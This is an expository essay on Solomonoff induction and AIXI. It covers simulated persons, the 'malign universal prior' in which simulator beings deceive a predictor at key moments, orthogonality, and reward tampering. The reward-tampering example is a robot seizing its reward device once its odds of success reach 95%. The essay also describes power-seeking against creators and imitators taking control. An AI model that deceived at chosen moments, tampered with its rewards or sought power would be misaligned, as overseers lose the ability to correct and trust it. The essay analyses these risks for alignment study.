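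Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* compares modeling people with modeling the planets. Early models of the planets used circles upon circles and didn't look much like the Solar System. Later models calculated each planet's position and its pull on the others from moment to moment. They were accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Similarly, the most accurate model of people might work by reproducing what happens in their heads. It would also have to predict that they talk about their own consciousness. If someone ran such a model of Yudkowsky and asked whether he was conscious, it would output "yes" for much the same reason that he says it.

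The case for moral concern rests on the idea that the right computation is enough for experience. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively endorse this idea, known as substrate independence, along with the claim that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. If they are right, such an emulation would be conscious even as part of a hypothesis inside a predictor. A model of an unhappy man called Fred could itself be an unhappy person, even if it isn't the same person as Fred.

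There could be a very large number of such people. If 20 yes-or-no details of Fred's memories and mood are uncertain, a predictor has about a million versions of him to consider. Arbital raises the worry that each version might suffer while the predictor runs it, and die when new evidence makes the predictor discard it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal. On that view, the harm wouldn't be reduced by most of the versions being nearly identical.

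Not everyone accepts the premise about computation. Bostrom and Shulman name John Searle and Ned Block among the philosophers they disagree with about it, and *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that there are no generally agreed criteria for when a system has experiences. Some people doubt that any machine could be conscious. If they are right, a perfect simulation of Ruth would have no experiences, even though it would answer every question as she does.

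Even if some programs are conscious, an accurate model of a person might not be. A model of an aeroplane can predict its speed from its shape, weight and engine power without simulating the air flowing over each part of the wing. Similarly, a model can often predict what people will do from a few facts about what they believe and want. Bostrom and Shulman think that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, which would exclude a 5,000-bit rule about keeping secrets. An efficient model might also use a probability distribution over a person's possible states, without calculating what happens to any particular version of that person.

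Yudkowsky replies that we don't know whether this kind of abstraction prevents consciousness. The elements of an abstract model still exist and interact in the computer, and the system they form might be conscious. His reply shows that the objection is inconclusive, but it gives no reason to think abstract models are conscious.

The argument from efficiency is weak for an ideal predictor, because Solomonoff induction does not favor programs that avoid detailed simulation. If the physical program predicts best, that program contains the detail. A program that looked up Ruth's replies in a table would need no process resembling thought, but the table would need an entry for every conversation she might have. This would make the program far longer than one that calculates the replies, so the universal prior would give it almost no weight.

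On the other hand, Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition, and defining a function like the universal prior doesn't create any people. The moral question arises only for a machine that carries out the calculation or approximates it. The approximation method described earlier runs all programs side by side, and some of them simulate people before they print any output. Given enough time, a machine using this method would simulate people even if its data were a string of zeros, so it would do so whether or not that helped it predict anything.

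*Dreams of AIXI* draws a different conclusion from the same picture of intelligence. It argues that if intelligence at its limit works by searching through simulated worlds, we should take seriously the argument that we are living in a simulation. Arbital treats that question separately from the moral problem of modeling people. A model of Ruth could be a person even if its experience were quite unlike the real Ruth's, so the moral problem doesn't depend on whether anyone could mistake a simulation for the real world.

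Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that labels some programs as definitely not people and returns "don't know" for the rest. It may fail to clear some programs that aren't people, but it must never clear one that is. A test that cleared nothing would meet this requirement but be useless. A good test would have to clear models that predict people well, and it is hard to see how to build one. It couldn't approve every program that models gravity, for example, because a large enough system of moving bodies could carry out any computation, including a person's thoughts. The test also mustn't simulate people to decide whether they are people.

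In the comments on Arbital's page, one critic suggested that an advanced AI could instead learn to predict which computations people would object to, and avoid those. He thought that a fairly basic understanding of people's views would be enough to rule out the worst cases, and that the AI could ask about the others. Yudkowsky answered that accurately predicting what someone would say about consciousness might itself require simulating that person in detail. Neither had a way to establish how much an AI could learn about people's views before its models of them became people.

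Removing the forbidden programs from Solomonoff induction would also weaken its guarantee. The mixture would no longer have a bounded loss relative to the excluded programs, and if one of them were the best predictor of Ruth, the mixture might never predict her as well as that program would. Its weight would move to the best remaining programs. Arbital warns that these might include loopholes, such as a program that the test classes as a model of gravity but that carries out her thoughts.

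## Could minds inside the hypotheses distort the predictions?

Simulated people could also make the predictions less accurate. If a program contains intelligent beings and its output depends on what they do, they could choose that output to influence whoever relies on it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that such beings might control much of the universal prior where it matters most. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with examples and estimates.

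The danger arises when people act on the predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which a person will think for a year in a sealed room and then produce some bits. Other people give an inductor data from a sensor and ask it to predict those bits. Whoever controls the prediction can affect what these people do.

### A detour through another universe

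Xu compares the universal prior to a programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A 1,000-letter program would normally take 10,000 letters. But the language has a four-letter command, "exec", that runs quoted text as ordinary code, so the shortest version takes 40 letters for the command and 1,000 for the quoted program. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

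The argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings arise and gain control of much of what happens there.
2. Some of these beings work out that people in other universes use the universal prior for important decisions, and identify the data behind those predictions.
3. They guess where in their own universe a program might read off its output, and write a copy of the data there.
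4. The resulting program is shorter than one that consists of our universe's laws and a bridge rule for our sensor, so it gets more weight.
5. At an important moment, the beings write something other than what our sensor is about to record.

For premise 1, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life. A program for it takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the machine. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take 8 bytes, and that a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals would take another 2. He puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain, because nobody has found such a pattern.

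Premise 2 requires the beings to have a motive. They might want good lives for people in other universes, or want someone to write a program that recreates them in one. The argument needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants have such a motive, even if most civilisations don't.

Xu illustrates premise 3 with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could make this program print whatever they liked by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, so the beings would look for simpler output rules and could write to many places at once.

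Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives needs no extra code for the deception, so it need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws, the starting pattern and the output rule, and the beings' plan follows from these.

### Which bits to compare

To compare the two kinds of program, suppose that the beings simulate many universes and give each one attention in proportion to its prior weight. Picking out our universe then costs them as many bits as its laws and starting state, which the direct program also has to specify, so these bits cancel. The simulators' program has more weight if

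$$S+D+A<B$$

Here *B* is the length of the bridge rule from our universe to the sensor, and *S* is the length of the other universe's program with its output rule. *D* is the number of bits that account for the chance that the beings decide to do this and guess that output rule correctly. If they succeed once in 1,000 cases, *D* is about 10 bits. *A* is the number of bits needed to single out our sensor among the important data streams in our universe.

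The following example uses Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits for the known laws of physics and Xu's figure of 128 bits. The other figures are invented.

| Part of the description | Direct program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 160,000 bits | 160,000 bits |
| Bridge rule to the webcam (*B*) | 10,000 | – |
| The other universe and its output rule (*S*) | – | 128 |
| The beings' decision and guess (*D*) | – | 100 |
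| Our webcam among important data streams (*A*) | – | 50 |
| Total | 170,000 | 160,278 |

The odds are 2<sup>9,722</sup> to 1 that the data come from simulators. With a bridge rule of 200 bits, the odds would instead be 2<sup>78</sup> to 1 in favor of the direct program. Hutter's figure of 111 bits for locating one person isn't enough to determine which case is more realistic, because it leaves out the rest of the bridge rule.

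*A* can be small because the beings ignore any sensor that nobody uses for decisions. They also favour users whose universal machine gives the beings' own universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on these cases saves 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this saving the anthropic update.

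Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a version by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws and differ only in how they begin. Wyeth concludes that the argument depends on whether the other universe takes more bits to describe than our predictor's location does, and he could not tell which takes more. Simulating our world a trillion times doesn't multiply the weight by a trillion, because it takes about 40 bits to specify one of the copies.

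### Cohen's rebuttal

Michael Cohen, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), doubts that the beings could find the output rule. He describes a program as a Turing machine that computes a universe on its work tapes and prints on a separate output tape. The output doesn't affect the universe, so the inhabitants never get evidence about the rule. In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions with three equally likely settings each, which makes 3<sup>80</sup> possible rules. Guessing the right one carries a penalty of about 127 bits, however intelligent the beings are.

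Christiano replied that the beings don't need to know which rule a program uses to read their universe. Many programs contain the same universe and differ only in how they read it, and the beings need to control the output of only some of them. They might encode the data in the highest-energy events in their universe, for example, or in a star-sized structure. A program that reads their message with 0 and 1 swapped prints the wrong data and is ruled out, so only programs that print what the beings intended keep any weight. Christiano argued that some rule of this type should be much simpler than one that reads a particular webcam, since nobody designed the webcam to be easy for a Turing machine to read.

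Cohen also argued that a program could make the anthropic update without any simulators. If "data that someone uses for important decisions" has a short definition, a program can search all universes for such data and print it, without later deceiving anyone. He estimated that this direct search takes 30 bits. For the simulators he estimated 18 bits for the beings to arise, 18 for the output to start only once they can control it, 40 for guessing the output rule, 15 for deciding to imitate important data and 5 for deciding to deceive. The total is 96 bits, which favors the direct search by 2<sup>66</sup> to 1. He later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which reduces the odds to 2<sup>51</sup> to 1. But his ranges were wide, with 18 to 100 bits for the direct search alone.

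In Christiano's view, for any program that can search universes for important predictions, there is a simpler related program that searches for a pattern civilisations can make on purpose. Beings who foresaw this would make the pattern. He also found 20 bits surprisingly high for the two decisions, since it means only one civilisation in a million goes through with the plan. The beings could even decide at random, and attempting the plan with a probability of 1% would add only 7 bits.

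None of these estimates is based on a calculation with an actual machine. The argument depends on differences of a few dozen bits between programs that nobody has written, and changing the universal machine could reverse those differences.

### One error at the right moment

The bound on Solomonoff induction's extra loss seems to rule out lasting influence. In a review of Xu's post, Wentworth pointed out that with enough data the inductor predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. The beings can influence the predictions only by sometimes predicting incorrectly, which reduces their weight. People could therefore train the inductor on plenty of data before asking it anything important.

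However, the bound limits only the total loss. In the example above, the simulators' program might print correct data for ten years and then one false bit. When the sensor contradicts that bit, the inductor eliminates the program, having lost about 9,722 bits, well within its bound of 170,000. If people have already acted on the prediction, the correction comes too late. Someone replied to Wentworth that the beings could also limit their deception to decisions where people never learn the right answer. Wentworth agreed that feedback was central. To remove the malign programs through training, people would need correct answers for every kind of question that the beings could recognise as important.

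Wentworth also noted that the bound doesn't cover a world that contains the inductor and responds to its forecasts, because such a world isn't computable. He argued that malign programs matter mainly where Solomonoff induction already fails for this reason. He expected that a better theory of reasoners that are part of the world they predict would remove both problems.

Experience may weaken the simulators' hypothesis in another way. To predict an intervention at a particular moment, a hypothesis has to specify the moment. At most about a million moments can be specified in under 20 bits, while the webcam sends 4 billion bits of uncompressed video every second. Wyeth infers that the moments at which interference is plausible become rarer, and that the inductor eventually learns that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. This could take a long time. If the hypothesis gives a 1% chance of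 interference at each important moment, it loses 0.0145 bits each time one passes normally, so the direct program would need about 670,000 such moments to make up 9,722 bits. Wei Dai doubts that the simulators' hypothesis would lose any weight at all, since the simulators could stop each simulation after interfering and use the computing power to start another that matches everything observed so far.

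### Costs and conflicting aims

The universal prior doesn't penalise long calculations, but the beings' calculations take up computing power that they could use for something else. They would have to simulate other civilisations in enough detail to learn what data those civilisations' inductors receive. Xu answers that most of this work only has to be done once, and that it may be worthwhile if it brings influence over many universes. This answer is weaker if the data depend on precise historical details, because the beings then need a separate detailed simulation for each target. Xu suggests a defence based on this, in which people could let such details determine which universal machine they use, so that the beings would need a lot of computation to find out whether it favours them.

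The beings may not even be able to simulate the inductor. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program can use it or simulate someone else using it. A commenter replied that understanding a predictor can take much less computation than running it. For instance, beings who know that their universe has a short program on some machine can infer that a predictor based on this machine gives that program a lot of weight, without calculating the predictor's forecasts. It is unclear whether they could learn enough this way to choose a useful lie.

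Different civilisations might also want different things, and their influences could cancel out. Xu thinks this is unlikely, because a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, and the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision may dominate. If 100 universes had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1%, giving each a hundredth of the influence on average. But they would have to keep to an agreement they couldn't discuss or enforce.

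### What the predictor would believe

Suppose the simulators' program did get nearly all the weight. The beings simulated our world to learn what the webcam records, so the program's calculations include the room and the people in it, as the direct program's do. The inductor would make the same forecasts as someone who believes in an ordinary physical world, until the beings interfered. But its favoured hypothesis would be that the data come from beings in another universe, which most people don't believe.

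The Game of Life grid beneath the atoms, discussed earlier, changed no forecasts, but simulators with aims of their own do change them, at the moments that matter most to people. For an agent such as AIXI, they can distort predictions about actions it never takes. In the discussion of his post, Wyeth noted that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. The agent notices if simulators fail to deliver a promised reward, but if they threaten to punish an action, it may never take that action and so never find out whether the threat was real, as with the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

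Wyeth used to think that if an ideal reasoner concludes that it is in a simulation, people should conclude the same about themselves. He partly changed his mind because a Solomonoff inductor doesn't expect to be running on a computer. Its prior barely favours a robot's data over a dust cloud's, so it would find it surprising to receive the data of an important decision-maker. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain this. People have less to explain because they already assume that anything capable of reasoning about the universe is part of it. Wyeth compares the inductor's reasoning to an argument for God from the fact that one is a thinking being rather than a rock. He no longer thinks the malign prior argument is obviously flawed, but still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

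In another review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy tells a story about a highly intelligent being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is not a milkmaid instead, and concludes that simulators would have a reason to simulate its point of view. A milkmaid who knew the same physics would find this much less convincing, since nobody would gain much by deceiving her. On this account, an inductor and a person could agree about everything around them and still disagree about its origin, because each is explaining their own observations.

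### Reasoners with limited computation

A mild penalty for slow programs, such as the speed prior's, wouldn't remove the problem, because it is far smaller than the simulators' lead in the example. A strict time limit does more, because it excludes any program that has to run a universe until a civilisation arises. One of Wyeth's commenters prefers an inductor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and still has a bounded loss relative to the best of them. Another objects that a strict limit also excludes an exact simulation of our universe. The best remaining program might then be an efficient learning method with aims of its own, which could predict well on average and choose when to make an error.

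Kosoy thinks the argument applies to any sufficiently capable reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. Such a reasoner could work out in general terms which simple universes contain simulators and what those simulators tend to want, and then act on the result, without having to run the other universe. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it.

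Others doubt that this matters much for real systems. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal*. Someone replied to Kosoy that a reasoner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself should have used that computing power to become smarter instead. Kosoy answered that reasoning about simulators needn't involve running them.

Kosoy's own remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory without a privileged observer. If hypotheses need no bridge rule, simulators can't gain weight by offering a shorter one. She says malign hypotheses would remain but lose their enormous advantage over the true one. An AI could then refuse to act until it was confident enough. The reply was that removing bridge rules might not be enough, because a confidence threshold of 99.9999999%, for example, protects the AI only if the true hypothesis is within about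 30 bits of the malign ones. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't. She suspects that two agents reasoning this way in the same universe would reach the same beliefs, so an AI would agree with its user, but she hasn't proved it.

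## Why does a shared world model not bring shared goals?

If no simulators interfere and the first five steps of the simplicity-prior argument hold, the agent has an accurate model of the world, including people and what they want. But what an agent does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs, and AIXI's formula specifies the two separately. An accurate model is therefore not enough to establish step 6, which concludes that the agent will share human goals or serve them.

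### Beliefs and goals in AIXI's formula

For each possible future, the formula multiplies the total reward by the combined weight of the environment programs that predict that future. We can replace the reward with any utility function *u* that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-|q|}$$

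The environment programs and their weights are the same as before, and the last sum does not depend on *u*. Two agents with the same history but different utility functions therefore have the same beliefs.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define this more general agent for histories of any length, including infinite ones. They require *u* to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can make only a small difference to it. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward at any step *t*, and the reward is worth 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Continuity doesn't favour human goals over others, because for any continuous *u* there is another continuous utility function that ranks all histories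 in the opposite order.

The designer also has to decide how to value a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle *t* is multiplied by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If the cycles after the end count for nothing, always taking action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 2/3, so the agent takes action 1. Another agent might agree about the chance of ending but value each missing cycle as if it had given a reward of 1. Always taking action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so this agent takes action 2.

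AIXI's standard goal is to get as much reward as possible, and it has to learn what earns reward. Genewein and colleagues note that its hypotheses therefore cover reward functions as well as how the environment behaves, with simpler reward functions more probable at the start. If one trainer rewards clean floors and another rewards dirty ones, AIXI will form different beliefs about what earns reward and act differently, although its goal of maximising total reward is the same in both cases.

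### Two agents with the same beliefs

A rice grower and a shepherd want to use the same meadow, and each is considering whether to open a sluice gate above it. They agree on the probability of every outcome, but their utilities are opposed:

| Outcome | Probability if the gate is open | Probability if it is shut | Value to the rice grower | Value to the shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded | 60% | 10% | 10 | 0 |
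| Damp | 30% | 30% | 4 | 6 |
| Dry | 10% | 60% | 0 | 10 |

For the rice grower, the expected value of opening the gate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2, and the expected value of keeping it shut is 2.2. For the shepherd, the values are 2.8 and 7.8. So the rice grower opens the gate and the shepherd keeps it shut.

Now heavy rain begins, and both revise their probabilities in the same way. With the gate open, the meadow has a 90% chance of flooding and a 10% chance of being damp. With it shut, the chances are 50% flooded, 40% damp and 10% dry. Opening the gate is now worth 9.4 to the rice grower and 0.6 to the shepherd, while shutting it is worth 6.6 and 3.4. The rice grower still opens the gate, and the shepherd still shuts it. Their two values add up to 10 for every outcome, so an action that is better on average for one is worse on average for the other. More evidence about the meadow could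 make them both indifferent, but it can't make them prefer the same action.

The rice grower may also understand the shepherd perfectly. He can predict what she will say about wet pasture and how she will feel when her sheep get foot rot. Understanding her doesn't change the 10 in his column, and he might even use what he knows to pick a night when she will be away.

### Knowing what people want without caring

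Con artists need to know what their victims hope for, because the fraud works by promising it. An agent with a good model of people could use it in the same way, or it could give their wishes no weight.

A standard example in the debate about AI is a machine whose programmers give it the goal of making people happy, and which then puts everyone on a drip of a pleasure-inducing drug. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains that in Yudkowsky's version, the machine listens to the protests, understands them and correctly concludes that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody built it to share their goals. This version therefore avoids the objection, raised by critics, that a machine too confused to know that people don't want this would be too confused to be dangerous.

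It is hard to solve this problem by telling the machine to do what its programmers mean if the machine starts out ignorant. The programmers have to write the goal before the machine understands them, so they can't rely on its later understanding to interpret what they wrote. Once it understands them, it will know what they meant but still follow the goal they actually gave it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether an advanced AI would have to receive its goals in this way. It cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models already understand morality well and are therefore less likely to exploit badly worded instructions. If a system understands people before it gets its instructions, the timing problem is much smaller. Designers could then use that understanding, but they would still have to make the system's actions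 depend on it, because a system can understand an instruction without intending to follow it.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, a general version of this separation. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

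In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence and isn't too complex to use. For example, a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it.

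In one of his arguments, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. If an Oracle is possible, we can connect it to a much less capable AI with some goal *G*. The AI asks about each available action and takes the one that serves *G* best, so the combined system pursues *G* with the Oracle's intelligence. Anyone who denies this must hold that nobody can build an Oracle, or that its predictions would get worse when the questioner had the wrong goal. AIXI's formula combines a predictor and a goal in much the same way.

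This argument doesn't show that such an agent could exist with realistic computing power. To argue that it could, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like agent with goal *G* to design a machine that could run in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even if the agent itself isn't. Someone who denies the thesis must say that the agent would fail, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too.

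*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim that such agents are possible, then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom himself notes that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give an AI an arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects people. But the possibility of such agents is enough to refute step 6, because if an agent could have the human world model and aim only to count sand, then human goals don't follow from the model.

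### Would moral truth motivate by itself?

One objection is that the sand-counter might stop once it discovered that other things matter more. This combines moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an action to be right has at least some motivation to do it. If both are correct, an agent that knew everything would know what is right and have some motivation to do it. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AI will agree about them.

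*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) examines this argument and a less abstract one. Smarter people tend to reason better and know more, and one would expect this to hold for morality too. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard. Neither set of examples is good evidence about agents unlike people, because everyone in them had a human brain and childhood.

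Dung replies that the argument from moral reasoning misunderstands the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. An agent can be excellent at working out what is right without having the goal of doing it, just as the rice grower can work out what the shepherd wants without wanting it himself.

The argument from realism and internalism is harder to answer, because on this view moral knowledge itself motivates an agent. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the argument fails, but Bostrom doesn't rely on him. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Or it might lack some faculty needed to comprehend moral facts fully, and so never acquire those beliefs, yet still be extremely good at prediction and planning. *The domain of orthogonality* disputes this defence, arguing that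 if moral truths motivate any agent that understands them, they would rule out a large share of the supposed combinations of intelligence and goals.

The dispute therefore depends on whether skill at prediction and planning includes the kind of understanding that motivates. For AIXI it does not. AIXI's hypotheses only assign probabilities to percepts. If a moral truth makes no difference to any percept, no data can count for or against it. If it does make a difference, perhaps because people who recognise an injustice protest against it, programs that represent it may gain weight, but the utility function stays the same. An internalist can say that AIXI therefore never really grasps moral truth, however well it predicts the protests. That answer protects internalism but gives up step 6, which relied on the understanding that comes with good prediction.

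Moral truth might also conflict with human goals. If eating meat is seriously wrong, for instance, an agent that followed the moral facts would oppose something billions of people want to do. *Against Coercion* accepts that an AI would adopt the objective values regardless of what its designers wanted, if it were a genuine moral agent.

### Would a good reasoner give up a foolish goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They say that general intelligence of the human kind also includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could think about this and change their mind, so one would expect an intellect far beyond ours to be able to do so too. Müller and Cannon accept that AIXI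 has no way to revise its reward function. They object that people who warn about superintelligence assume general intelligence when describing its power, but instrumental intelligence when describing its goals.

However, an agent reflecting on a goal needs something to judge it by. A person might give up counting sand because it is boring or leaves no time for friends, but then they already cared about avoiding boredom and having friends. An agent that cares only about the count has nothing to weigh it against. Bostrom points out that such an agent has a reason to keep its goal, because if it stopped wanting to count, less sand would get counted.

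He mentions some exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because it has a goal about what kind of agent to be. It might also drop part of a goal that takes up more memory than it is worth. None of these changes leads towards human goals in particular. People sometimes come to agree after reflection, but they also start with much in common.

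Armstrong adds that anyone who builds an AI for a purpose has a reason to stop its goals from drifting. For all superintelligent agents to end up sharing a few goals, every attempt to prevent this would have to fail, including attempts by designers who knew about the problem. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

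The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday, even though he knows he will mind the agony when Tuesday comes. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the preference is not necessarily unintelligent, since the man could still be extremely good at planning. He might book all his dental work for Tuesdays, refuse the anaesthetic if it would make him drowsy the next day, and correctly predict how much he will regret it.

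### Goals affect what an agent learns

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an absolute separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs. A bee learns which flowers have nectar, for example, but not which plants make good firewood. This account is plausible for learners that lack the resources to learn everything. Solomonoff induction has no such limit and learns from all its data, whether or not the information is useful.

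But goals also affect which data an agent receives. Suppose the rice grower and the shepherd each have a meadow, and neither knows how often opening the gate causes a flood. Under Laplace's rule, both start with an estimate of 1/2. The rice grower opens his gate on 20 nights and gets 18 floods, which raises his estimate to 19/22, or about 86%. The shepherd never opens hers, so her estimate stays at 1/2. They would agree again if they exchanged records, because both use the same rule. Otherwise, the difference can last as long as they keep acting this way. Leike and Hutter showed that the same can happen to AIXI.

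Some utility functions encourage learning. Wyeth and Hutter mention Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which seek surprising observations for their own sake. Such an agent would try the gate both ways while it still had something to learn.

Agents with different goals are therefore less likely to have the shared world model that step 6 starts from. An agent that wants only to count sand may have little reason to talk to people, and could remain ignorant of much of what they value. The con artist has strong reasons to study them. The two would have very different models of human minds, even though neither wants what people want.

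### When the reward is a percept

AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept, like the pixels from its camera. The designers may mean the reward to stand for something else, such as a clean floor, but the formula adds up only the reward numbers AIXI receives.

In an example with invented figures, a cleaning robot has 1,000 cycles left and can get a reward of 0.9 per cycle by cleaning, for a total of 900. It could instead try to take over the device that sends the reward. If this works, it gets 1 in every remaining cycle, but if it fails, the designers cut off its rewards and it gets nothing. With an 80% chance of success, tampering has an expected value of 800, so the robot cleans. Once it understands the wiring and the staff's habits well enough to raise the chance to 95%, the expected value rises to 950, so it tampers. Improving the robot's world model has made it stop doing what the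 designers meant. It may also predict that they will be dismayed, but this affects its choice only if dismayed designers are more likely to stop it.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) distinguishes two forms of the problem. In self-delusion, an agent manipulates its own observations. An agent can also corrupt the reward generator, which may mean manipulating the people who give the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter cite an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever kind of reward they gave it, because power would help it protect its future rewards from anyone who might reduce them.

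This weakens another of Armstrong's arguments, that AIXI will pursue any measurable goal if someone pairs the goal with a reward signal. He sets aside the difficulties of measuring goals, but AIXI may prefer to control the signal itself. Replacing the reward with another function of percepts doesn't solve the problem. If *u* counts camera frames that show a clean floor, the agent can score as well by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens as by mopping. Hibbard proposes utility functions defined on the agent's learned model of the environment, and the next section discusses whether that model contains anything suitable. An agent that wants only a high number still counts against step 6, because people don't have that goal either.

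### A predictor that acts out its predictions

Solomonoff induction has no utility function, so it has no goals of its own. But someone could connect it to a keyboard and have it imitate Ruth, the office worker from an earlier section, by sampling each keystroke from its predictions of what she would type. If the predictions are accurate, the machine will keep the surprise party secret from Clara about as reliably as Ruth does, even though nobody gave it that goal.

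Here the machine acts on a human being's goals, so step 6's conclusion is nearly true. It does so because of how someone connected the predictor to the keyboard. With the same world model, the inductor could instead act out a con artist or his victim, or supply predictions to a planner that counts sand.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept extinction. A machine that took control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training makes imitations better. By contrast, they regard agents that plan over the long term and are trained for competence as a serious danger.

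An imitator's accuracy limits how far it can depart from the person it imitates. Suppose hypotheses that predict Ruth correctly have 99.9% of the weight, and she has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible. The chance that the machine does it is then at most 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001, or about 0.1%. Nearly all of that upper limit comes from the remaining hypotheses, so the machine's safety depends on what those hypotheses predict.

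In most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer, some part of the imitator takes over for its own ends. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part that decides has the goal of accuracy. That part might seize control of the world to get more resources for predicting. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a computation. A model in which its choices affect nothing else is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world, and explains the part's experience just as well. The part would therefore have no reason to look for a way out of the computer.

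Yudkowsky also argues that an imitator of people who plan must contain the ability to plan, and that this ability could be used to take over. The reply is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A subroutine might calculate which emails Ruth would send to order some computers, but no computers arrive unless something sends the emails. Predicting Ruth also doesn't require making plans that use every resource in reach, since she doesn't make such plans.

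David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal in the best way" may be a simpler description of someone's actions than "achieve it as a human would". An imitator might then learn the first description and pursue the goal without human restraint. Cohen and Hutter think the data would rule out the first description, because even very diligent people don't take over the world to make sure a paper has no errors. A hypothesis that described human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few would also be more complicated than one that described human behaviour throughout.

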